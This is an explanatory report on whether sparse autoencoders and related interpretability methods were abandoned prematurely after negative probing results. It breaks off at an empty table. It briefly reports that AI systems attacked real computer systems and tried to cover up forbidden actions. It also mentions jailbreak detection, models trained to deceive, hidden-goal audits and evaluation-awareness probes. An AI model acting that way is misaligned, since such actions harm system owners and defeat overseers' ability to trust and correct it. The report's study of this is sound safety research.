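# Overcorrection and Premature Abandonment After an Alignment Method Is Reassessed

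## What does it mean to abandon an alignment method too early?

Premature abandonment means that researchers stop working on a method or using it while it still has uses that better-informed researchers would pursue. AI alignment is a young field, and great excitement about a technique can turn into general disappointment in about two years. When new tests or arguments lower the field's estimate of a method (a reassessment), researchers have to decide how much of the work to give up. If their belief in the method or their effort on it falls further than the negative evidence supports, they have overcorrected.

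*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on which more than 100 conference participants from 13 countries gave feedback, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that current work focuses more on behaviour than on goals or values. According to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, this is because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

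Behaviour alone can mislead, though, and some of it is too complicated for a person to judge. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that look inside a model, known as interpretability, and in methods that help people judge its outputs. Of the four methods discussed here, sparse autoencoders, activation steering and the study of individual neurons belong to interpretability, and debate is a way of judging outputs.

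### How the methods work

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, distinguished between a language model's parameters and its activations. The parameters are the billions of numbers that make up the network, and the activations are the numbers it computes on its way from a prompt to an answer. Each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of them, which changes with the prompt. Anyone running the model can see all of these numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

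Each position in the list is a neuron, and most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *The Story So Far* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Neuron 1 alone then tells an observer little, since it fires for both cats and chairs. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic. Using such combinations, a network with only tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions of concepts.

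A linear probe detects one concept from the whole list of activations. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, record the activations for both, and fit a simple classifier. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In another example from the same blog post, a network has three neurons, and their average activations for texts about cats might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and a new text whose activations point roughly the same way is probably about cats. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built such a probe for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A probe takes little compute, but it finds only what its makers thought to look for and could supply examples of.

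A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second neural network, which researchers train on the first one's activations. One half of it, the encoder, turns a list of activations *x* into a list *z* that is usually much longer and consists almost entirely of zeros. The other half, the decoder, uses *z* to build a reconstruction *x̂* of the original. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give one common training objective, which is to make this sum as small as possible:

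‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so it grows when the network uses many of them, and λ sets the weight of this term. (Another version drops the second term and keeps only the *K* largest entries.) The design assumes that one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent, so a network limited to a few entries at a time will tend to give each concept its own entry.

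Each entry is a feature. Researchers, or a language model they use, find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it takes high values. Peng and colleagues show one that responds to a passage on Byzantine art, to "Eastern Roman Empire", and to French and Spanish phrases about the same state. Nobody had asked for this feature, and its label, "Byzantine Empire", came afterwards.

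Activation steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Researchers choose a direction *v* and add it at some strength α while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*v*. In the best-known demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and increased its strength. When a user asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The researchers changed the model's behavior without hidden instructions or further training. The direction came from an SAE, but directions can also come from averaged examples, as with the cats, so a poor result for steering with SAE features need not count against steering in general.

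*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different difficulty, which is that people can neither demonstrate some tasks to a machine nor judge the results. They can judge a robot's backflip by watching it, even if they cannot demonstrate one, but the answer to a harder task may contain a flaw too subtle for them to spot. The paper proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system told the most useful truth.

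In their example, one system proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, rather than compare every destination on every count. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim that Irving and colleagues themselves treat as open to experiment.

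### Three verdicts on a disappointing method

Researchers usually judge a method by comparing it with a baseline, the simpler or standard technique for the same job. Comparisons are more informative when they use a downstream task, a practical task that one can describe without mentioning the method. For example, spotting harmful requests to a chatbot is a downstream task, unlike producing tidy features.

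In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team published a post on a test of this sort. They reported in its opening summary that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. They judged that SAEs would not be a "game-changer" for interpretability, but they did not think that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. People who retell such a post tend to keep only one of these three judgements.

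A finding that a method loses to a baseline on a task is a measurement that other people can repeat. It holds for the task, model, baseline and version of the method that the experimenters chose. Even on that task, the method may still be useful. Smith and colleagues, for example, had said that they would be encouraged by an SAE that only came close to the baseline, provided it worked in a substantially different way.

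"It will not transform the field" is a forecast, and no single experiment can settle it. Smith and colleagues based theirs on several groups' reports that SAEs had done worse than other methods on different tasks, on defects in the features, and on a shortage of convincing wins. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat the alternatives. That is a good argument for withdrawing investment that was justified by the hope of a transformation, but it has little bearing on investment made for more modest reasons.

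Calling a method useless is a claim about every task, including those nobody has tried. Repeated failures make the claim more likely to be true, but only to the extent that the tests covered tasks where the method had a chance. Few specialists make the claim outright. The bleakest published judgement comes close. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in AI Frontiers, claims that no finding from roughly fifteen years of interpretability projects has "stood the test of time". According to the summary accompanying the Wiblin interview, Nanda considers SAEs "useful but overhyped", which is a forecast with an explicit exception for their remaining uses.

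A team that deprioritises a method decides to put less effort into it, without claiming that it is worthless. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment", that SAEs would stay in their toolkit, and that they could return to this research if they saw an important and tractable direction or significant progress on the core defects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which describes the wider change of course by the same group at Google DeepMind, gives comparative advantage as one of the grounds for choosing problems. A team with limited people may leave a method because other problems better suit the team's strengths, and still want others to carry on with it.

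Abandonment by a whole field is different, because nobody is left to notice if the method starts to work. It can also happen without a collective decision, since each team can deprioritise the method for sensible reasons of its own and assume that another team will keep going. Imprecise summaries may speed this up. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher who thinks well of SAEs, later summarised the DeepMind post by writing that the team was "stopping work on them", which is much harsher than what the team had written.

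Abandoning a method does no harm when a better one has taken over its job. But a method can have several jobs, and a replacement may do only some of them. A linear probe can replace an SAE when someone can name a property and label examples of it, but it can't help list properties that nobody has thought of. A field can also keep using a method after giving up larger hopes for it. Astral Codex Ten describes how researchers gave up the hope of one true technique, but it also describes SAEs as good enough for some types of everyday work.

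### A working test for premature abandonment

It is hard to show that a method was abandoned too early, so this report uses its own working test. The test does not come from any of the researchers whose decisions are being judged. A method was abandoned too early if three things are true.

1. The method has residual value: there is some use in which it adds something, at its cost, even after its larger promise has failed.
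2. Effort on the method, or actual use of it, has fallen below what that residual value warrants.
3. The evidence that drove the fall did not bear on that use.

A hypothetical medical case illustrates the conditions. Suppose a blood test detects 90 percent of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of people who do not. Health officials use it to screen 100,000 members of the public, 100 of whom have the disease. The test flags 90 of those 100 people and 4,995 healthy people, so fewer than 2 percent of positive results are correct. The officials rightly cancel the screening programme.

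Suppose doctors refer 1,000 patients to a hospital because of their symptoms, and half of them have the disease. The same test gives 450 correct positives and 25 false ones, so about 95 percent of the positives are correct. If the only other way to confirm the diagnosis is surgery, the test is well worth using in the hospital. But suppose the hospital doctors hear that the test "failed", stop ordering it and send every patient for surgery. They have abandoned it prematurely, because the test had residual value, its use fell to nothing, and they were reacting to a trial on the general public that could not show how it performs on referred patients.

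Small changes to the story change the answer. If a new scan confirms the diagnosis just as well and costs less, the old test has no residual value and has simply been replaced. If the manufacturer stops trying to improve the test but hospitals keep ordering as many as they need, the test is not underused. If the doctors gave the test up because a small trial on referred patients happened, by bad luck, to go badly, they made a mistake, but they based it on relevant evidence. The remedy for that mistake is a larger trial, whereas people who misread a trial as answering a question it wasn't designed to answer need to reread it.

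Whether any alignment method meets all three conditions is disputed, and SAEs are one example. Peng and colleagues in effect argue that SAEs meet the third. They point out that the unfavourable evaluations started with a known concept and tested whether the SAE could act on it, for example by deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The favourable results came from work that used SAEs to find unknown concepts, such as what about a headline predicts how many readers engage with it. On this account, the unfavourable results do not bear on discovery, just as the screening trial did not bear on the hospital.

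Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised a related objection in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield classifiers that handle unfamiliar data much better than an ordinary probe does, so the experiment was a poor test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. The DeepMind side replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, that probes succeeded at it and SAEs did not, and that the team had weighed many results together. The two sides are partly talking about different uses, since a result can be strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors without being much evidence against using them to discover what there is to detect.

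The residual value of SAEs is also in doubt. One reply to Marks in the same thread granted that SAEs might help researchers generate hypotheses, but questioned whether they do so better than techniques that need neither access to a model's internals nor a large upfront investment. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, the SAEs that Nanda's team made for Gemma 2, a family of Google models, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3. Researchers who download the finished SAEs avoid most of this investment, so an SAE can be worth using even if it isn't worth building. Other critics doubt the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines stay competitive with a fully trained SAE on four evaluation metrics.

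The second condition may be the hardest to establish, because it requires some idea of how much effort is right. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. If so, even a steep fall could have reduced the work to the right amount. A few months later, Peng and colleagues called SAEs underexplored for discovery. Both can be true if researchers had put their effort into the wrong uses.

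The word "overcorrection" comes from the researchers involved. Garriga-Alonso used it in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* (November 2025) about colleagues who told him that SAEs do not work and implied that he should work on something else. He also admitted that SAEs had not helped at all in his own research. Because he reported conversations and did not count people or projects, his essay is decent evidence that the mood changed but weak evidence of how much work stopped.

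## What did the reassessment of sparse autoencoders find, and what did researchers do next?

Researchers who took up SAEs in 2023 and 2024 hoped for a dictionary of everything a model represents. As Nanda later described it, they wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally leave nothing out. Completeness mattered most to people pursuing enumerative safety, a plan to search a full list of a model's concepts for signs of deception. Finding none would be reassuring if the list were complete, but would mean little if a third of the concepts were missing.

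Nobody has a correct list of a model's features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so researchers instead measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this work and later called it a tactical error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, it had learned little about whether an SAE could make any activation readable. Reconstruction errors shrank, but nobody knew what the more accurate SAEs could do that the less accurate ones could not.

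### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful user requests, even when they include a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals.

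An ordinary linear probe uses thousands of activations at once, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse SAE probe uses only a few features, and the team predicted that it would therefore generalize better to out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the examples used in training.

The team took harmful training requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. After adding jailbreaks and other variations, it had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and included prompts that look toxic but are innocent. The team trained on four jailbreaks and tested on two others. Some prompts paired harmful text with a harmless instruction, such as counting the words, and these instructions also differed between training and testing. Because of these differences, a probe that had only memorised the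 look of the training set should have performed poorly on the out-of-distribution examples.

The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. After disappointing early results, the team suspected that its SAEs were the problem, because it had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's chat replies. It trained new SAEs on real chats and adapted the old ones. Both changes improved the SAE probes, but the linear probe still performed better.

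The team scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single SAE feature scored lower, though sometimes only slightly. Probes with five or more SAE features closed most of the gap and were nearly perfect on the training and validation sets, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the reverse.

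With the baseline at 0.999, no SAE could have won by a meaningful margin, which limits what the experiment shows about harder tasks. The result still counts against the prediction, because the SAE probes did worse on the data where they should have been more robust. Some of the loss arose before anyone chose any features. When the team trained a dense probe, which uses every number in its input, on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data. The SAE had discarded information that a probe needs mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

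Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs fell short. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the linear probe combined many concepts. Or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE missed it, which better training could fix. They became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned up the data, which helped both kinds of probe. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

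### A test on 113 datasets

Any single task may be a poor fit for a method, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks include identifying whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the DeepMind one, so the two are not fully independent.

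To build an SAE probe, the researchers ran each text through the SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

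Their main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", asks what SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods. Let *B* be the set of baselines and *S* the set of SAE probes. For any set of methods *P*, let *A*(*P*) be the test score of whichever method in *P* did best on separate validation data. The value of SAE probes on a dataset is then:

*A*(*B* ∪ *S*) − *A*(*B*)

This tests residual value better than a ranking of methods does. A method that usually loses can still add value if it sometimes wins and the validation data show when. The value can also be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the final test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and then 0.86. A practitioner would choose the SAE probe and score 0.03 lower in the final test than with the baseline.

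With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs under these normal conditions but hoped for more in difficult ones. They therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipped labels made the validation data unreliable too, so in those tests they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Across all of these settings, SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement.

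Some of the design choices hurt SAEs and others helped them. All the probes used layer 20, which the researchers chose because the baselines did best there. When training data were very scarce, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which may have lowered the results of the set of methods that included them. They also used test scores to choose which SAEs to use, which gave SAEs a small unfair advantage. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline, without the selection step, the SAE probe still lost.

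The researchers also had to explain why a group at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. That group had used a single dataset, about biological weapons, and had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token (a word or fragment of a word). On 60 of their datasets, switching to the highest value raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When they let the baseline read the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7 percent, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with a baseline that read only the last token.

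One failure appeared in a test on eight datasets with shifted data. A feature that a language model had labelled as mentions of living rooms identified almost perfectly which English sentences contained the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had learned something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its label.

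Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer kinds of SAE did not clearly improve probing. Across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, scores trended slightly upward, but the trend was not statistically significant. They called their work a single rigorous data point rather than a wholesale critique of SAEs, and granted that even a model's "true" concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

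### Doubts about the dictionary itself

Other results cast doubt on what an SAE's features represent. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and had a language model label the features. According to Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, this seemed to work just as well as on trained models. He blames the automatic labelling more than the SAEs, but a readable label still cannot by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs learn different features from the same data. If SAEs were finding a single correct dictionary, repeated attempts should produce the same features.

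SAEs also have faults that anyone can see by inspecting them. Some features fail to respond to many of the texts that contain their concept, and some concepts have no feature at all. Others respond to a large share of all text and seem to mean nothing. Smith and colleagues traced this last fault to the way they trained their SAEs. If feature *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of tokens, the usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the *p*ᵢ. One feature active on half of all tokens therefore costs the same as fifty features active on 1 percent each. The team tried a penalty proportional to this sum instead:

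Σ *p*ᵢ(1 + *p*ᵢ/*p*₀)

With *p*₀ set at 10 percent, for example, the penalty is 3.0 for the single frequently active feature and 0.55 for the fifty rare ones combined. The new penalty removed nearly all of the over-active features and made the SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse, so at least one prominent fault was fixable. The team wrote that fixable faults are extremely hard to tell from fundamental ones, and that this was a reason not to make confident statements about future SAEs.

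### What Google DeepMind's team gave up and what it kept

The team gave up hope that SAEs would be transformative, only partly because of its own experiment, which it called "disheartening but not enough to pivot on". Other groups had reported that SAEs did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering them, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

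Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs". The use that excited them most was exploratory debugging, which means investigating a strange behaviour in a model when nobody yet knows the cause. They advised researchers who continued working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a modest change to the training objective that seemed to reduce two known faults. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with fewer resources, since people who no longer expect a perfect dictionary have less reason to use the resources needed to pursue one.

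The team planned to compare versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. Garriga-Alonso later named probes as the team's new subject, but the post had not listed them among these plans, though it did recommend them for monitoring that uses little compute.

### Marks and Nanda on what the tests showed

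Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might do no better in these experiments, which is close to what Kantamneni and colleagues conceded about "true" concepts. He thought the experiments tested the claim that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that this claim is not really about SAEs.

He also argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from strong baselines. When a simple technique matches an SAE, it may show that the SAE's success was less impressive than it looked, or that the task never needed interpretability. He gave the example of an experiment in which teams had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative. Marks took that result almost entirely as evidence that the task did not need interpretability.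 He said the same of linear probes, which he does not regard as interpretability when people use them purely as classifiers. If he is right, these results are not a reason to leave SAEs for another interpretability method.

Nanda answered that the probing result was one factor among several, though an emotionally salient one, and that his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. He added that the few successes of SAEs had felt contrived or limited to discovery. He took the size of the gap between the SAE and the linear probe as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also agreed that the tasks could have been much better chosen, and asked for suggestions.

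Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the features' labels and remove the ones that looked irrelevant. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled examples that isolated gender. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model ranking the features by relevance. Pruning raised the score on two of the three, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift in the data had lowered it. Marks also admitted that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on his own task, which made him less confident that removing features would succeed on harder ones.

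The two sides were closer by the end of the thread. Marks accepted that people who had counted on enumerative safety probably had to lower their expectations considerably. He had never counted on it himself, and treated SAEs as a kind of fancy clustering loosely tied to a model's workings. He attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated, and thought most of it lay in overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a model is stating its own beliefs or repeating those of its listeners. One commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if a team put as much work into creating suitable data as into interpretability, and nobody settled the point.

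Marks's objection to the probing results seems right, but it doesn't affect some of the other evidence. The living-room feature, for example, bears directly on whether features are crisp. Even if Gemma itself stores the English and French phrases separately, an SAE that copied this faithfully would still be an awkward tool for someone who wanted the concept.

### Overcorrection or a change of strategy?

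In his November 2025 essay, Garriga-Alonso granted that SAEs recover only about 80 percent of the variation in a model's activations and that many of their features make no sense, but he still thought a good portion of the features do make sense. He also pointed out that researchers can study how features combine without a perfect SAE, by adding an "error" term that stands for whatever the SAE missed. If the error term matters for some behaviour, they know their explanation has left out something important.

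But his main reason for continuing was the original hope. He considers finding a model's concepts the only way to understand fully how it thinks, and he wanted researchers to try many more engineering ideas. This weakens *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* as a reply to the negative results, because those results count most against that hope. The case for overcorrection is stronger for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, which the probing studies barely tested. He also reports that Lee Sharkey's group had given up SAEs for theoretical reasons and turned to breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations, so at least one group left for reasons unrelated to how SAEs performed in comparisons.

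About two weeks later, on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues published Google DeepMind's new approach. They gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as their goal, though they called it one bet among several and did not ask others to stop. They recommended that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They also suggested about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for such a task.

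SAEs are their main example of what goes wrong without one. They described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery without labels, but advised anyone who already knows what to study to build a dataset instead. They had deprioritised SAE research because it did not seem "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". They also noted that Nguyen and colleagues had found SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, although not when all the text was in English.

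*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach favours whatever beats a baseline over whatever produces understanding. Researchers compare interpretability with methods that never look inside the model and so avoid the extra work it requires. The worry applies particularly to SAEs, since a discovery is harder to score than a classifier. Google DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this objection, writing that a measurable task, such as finding a model's hidden goal, can itself be about understanding. Researchers can also make a prediction from their explanation of a behaviour and check whether it comes true.

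Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

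Lindsey first cites new demands on the team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. A team can have good reason to move people onto such work even if its older method works as well as ever, so the change at Anthropic is poor evidence about how well SAEs work.

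### Did work on SAEs decline?

SAE research lost its central place at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but continued at both. In December 2025, nine months after announcing that it was deprioritising SAEs, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a second open collection of them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of how to predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. The June issue published work on turn-averaged SAEs, a new variety whose developers called SAEs "a valuable tool".

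By then, the same researchers had other methods to work on. Anthropic's October update was about the Jacobian lens, a different technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, it needs no labelled examples, and Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The paper's authors included both Kantamneni, a leading author of the negative results on SAEs, and Marks, one of the main critics of those results.

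Published estimates of the number of researchers do not show how far SAE work fell. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the interpretability field had not followed Google DeepMind by the end of 2025. But reverse-engineering includes much besides SAEs, and a single year's estimate cannot reveal a trend. The field had also grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Nanda, so the share of researchers working on SAEs could have fallen sharply while their number held steady.

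## What are sparse autoencoders still useful for?

SAEs are most useful for finding patterns in large collections of text when nobody knows beforehand which concepts matter. In several such tests, they found more than language models that read the texts directly, and cost less. SAEs have also helped in safety audits of new models, but a newer method did better at this in a direct comparison.

### What a reconstruction loses

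Take a list *x* of *n* activations and an SAE with *m* features, of which at most *K* may be active at once. In the version that Peng and colleagues describe as common in recent work, the encoder and the decoder are:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

The encoder matrix *E* gives every feature a score. TopK sets all but the *K* largest scores to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative scores that remain. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is one feature's direction, so *x̂* adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. This version has no sparsity penalty, so training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b*, *c* and *d* only to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

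Since *z* depends only on *x*, and *x̂* only on *z*, a classifier that reads *z* is also a classifier of *x* that happens to compute *z* first. The best possible classifier of *x* must therefore do at least as well. In information theory, for any label *y*:

*I*(*y*; *x̂*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *x*)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose an SAE has only two features, each of which copies one of two activations, and *K* is 1, so it keeps only the larger one. The SAE then reconstructs both (3, 1) and (3, 0) as (3, 0). If the second activation marks sarcasm, a probe on the original activations can distinguish the texts that produced these two inputs, but no probe on the reconstructions can.

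That is why a labelled probe should do better once someone has named the concept and collected plenty of examples. The inequality does not determine what happens when examples are scarce. An SAE might help in that case by filtering out irrelevant information, since an ordinary linear probe cannot perform the TopK step. This had to be tested experimentally, and the comparison on 113 datasets went against it.

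### Known and unknown concepts

In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng and colleagues apply their distinction between known and unknown concepts beyond the probing tests. Steering a model towards a concept, or removing one from it, involves a known concept because a person supplies it at the start. Finding out which concepts a model represents while it writes a rhyme is a search for unknown concepts.

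"Unknown" here means only that the analyst doesn't know which concept matters. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but an analyst may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline. An SAE provides a finite list of fairly precise candidates, which the analyst can filter by whatever criterion suits the question. In the rhyme example, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of an SAE on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. If the feature had responded to all animals, they could not have told whether the model was planning its rhyme.

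A faulty feature does less harm as a source of hypotheses than as a detector. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" responds to only 40 percent of the headlines that express surprise. A detector that relies on it misses the other 60 percent, and its user may never find out. An analyst who uses it to suggest a hypothesis can have someone label every headline for surprise and compare the click rates of headlines with and without it, a check that doesn't depend on the feature. If the feature was mislabelled and actually responded to exclamation marks, surprise will probably fail to predict clicks and the analyst will drop the hypothesis.

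Such checks cover only the hypotheses on the list. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the checks will not reveal the omission, so an SAE can provide hypotheses to test but cannot show that there is nothing to find. The checks are easiest when the hypothesis is about text that people can read. A hypothesis about what a model is "thinking" needs a less direct test, such as changing the activations and observing the output.

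Some researchers may think that the most important problems involve known concepts, so success at discovering new ones is a poor reason to do more SAE research. Peng and colleagues reply with a list of open questions in several fields, such as which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome and what information judges use in bail decisions. This is a good answer for social scientists. How good it is for AI safety depends on how much of the danger lies in problems that nobody has foreseen, and even Marks, who defends SAEs, attributes only about a third of interpretability's value to such problems.

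Others may find the distinction too neat. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may still be useful for known concepts, and mention encouraging results, especially where cost matters. But they made the distinction after most of the results were in, so it was bound to fit those results. A fairer test is whether it predicts later ones, and SAEs failed at a discovery task in one of the audits described below.

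Unstable features would also undermine discovery, since two SAEs trained on the same data might suggest different hypotheses. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that much of the instability comes from how many features an SAE has. According to their theory, a small SAE learns the most common concepts in its data, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. So an analyst can expect the most common concepts to reappear, but should not treat the absence of a rare one as meaningful. They tested models that produce embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, so the results may not apply to a chatbot's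 internal activations.

### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a procedure called HypotheSAEs. One example uses data from the website Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers one of two headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The goal was to learn what the headlines that got more clicks had in common.

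1. They converted each headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and trained an SAE on the embeddings. Because it only had to cover one kind of text, it needed only about a thousand features.
2. They fitted a regression that predicted the winner from the features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained.
3. They showed a language model, GPT-4o, headlines on which a feature was strongly or weakly active, and asked what concept separated them. It proposed three labels per feature, and they kept the one that best matched the feature on 200 sample texts.
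4. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, read about 4,400 pairs that had played no part in the earlier steps and marked which headlines fitted each label. A new regression tested all 20 labels together, with a significance threshold of 0.0025 to allow for the number of tests.

Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses passed. Headlines did better when they referred to someone being surprised, shocked or unprepared, or described embarrassing situations. They did worse when they included a question for the reader, mentioned environmental problems or described something good for a community.

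Movva and colleagues ran three other methods on the same data. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, out of 20, and the AUC of all 20 together. The last two columns are for a different dataset, US Congress speeches.

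| Method | Passed (headlines) | AUC (headlines) | Cost (speeches) | Time (speeches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
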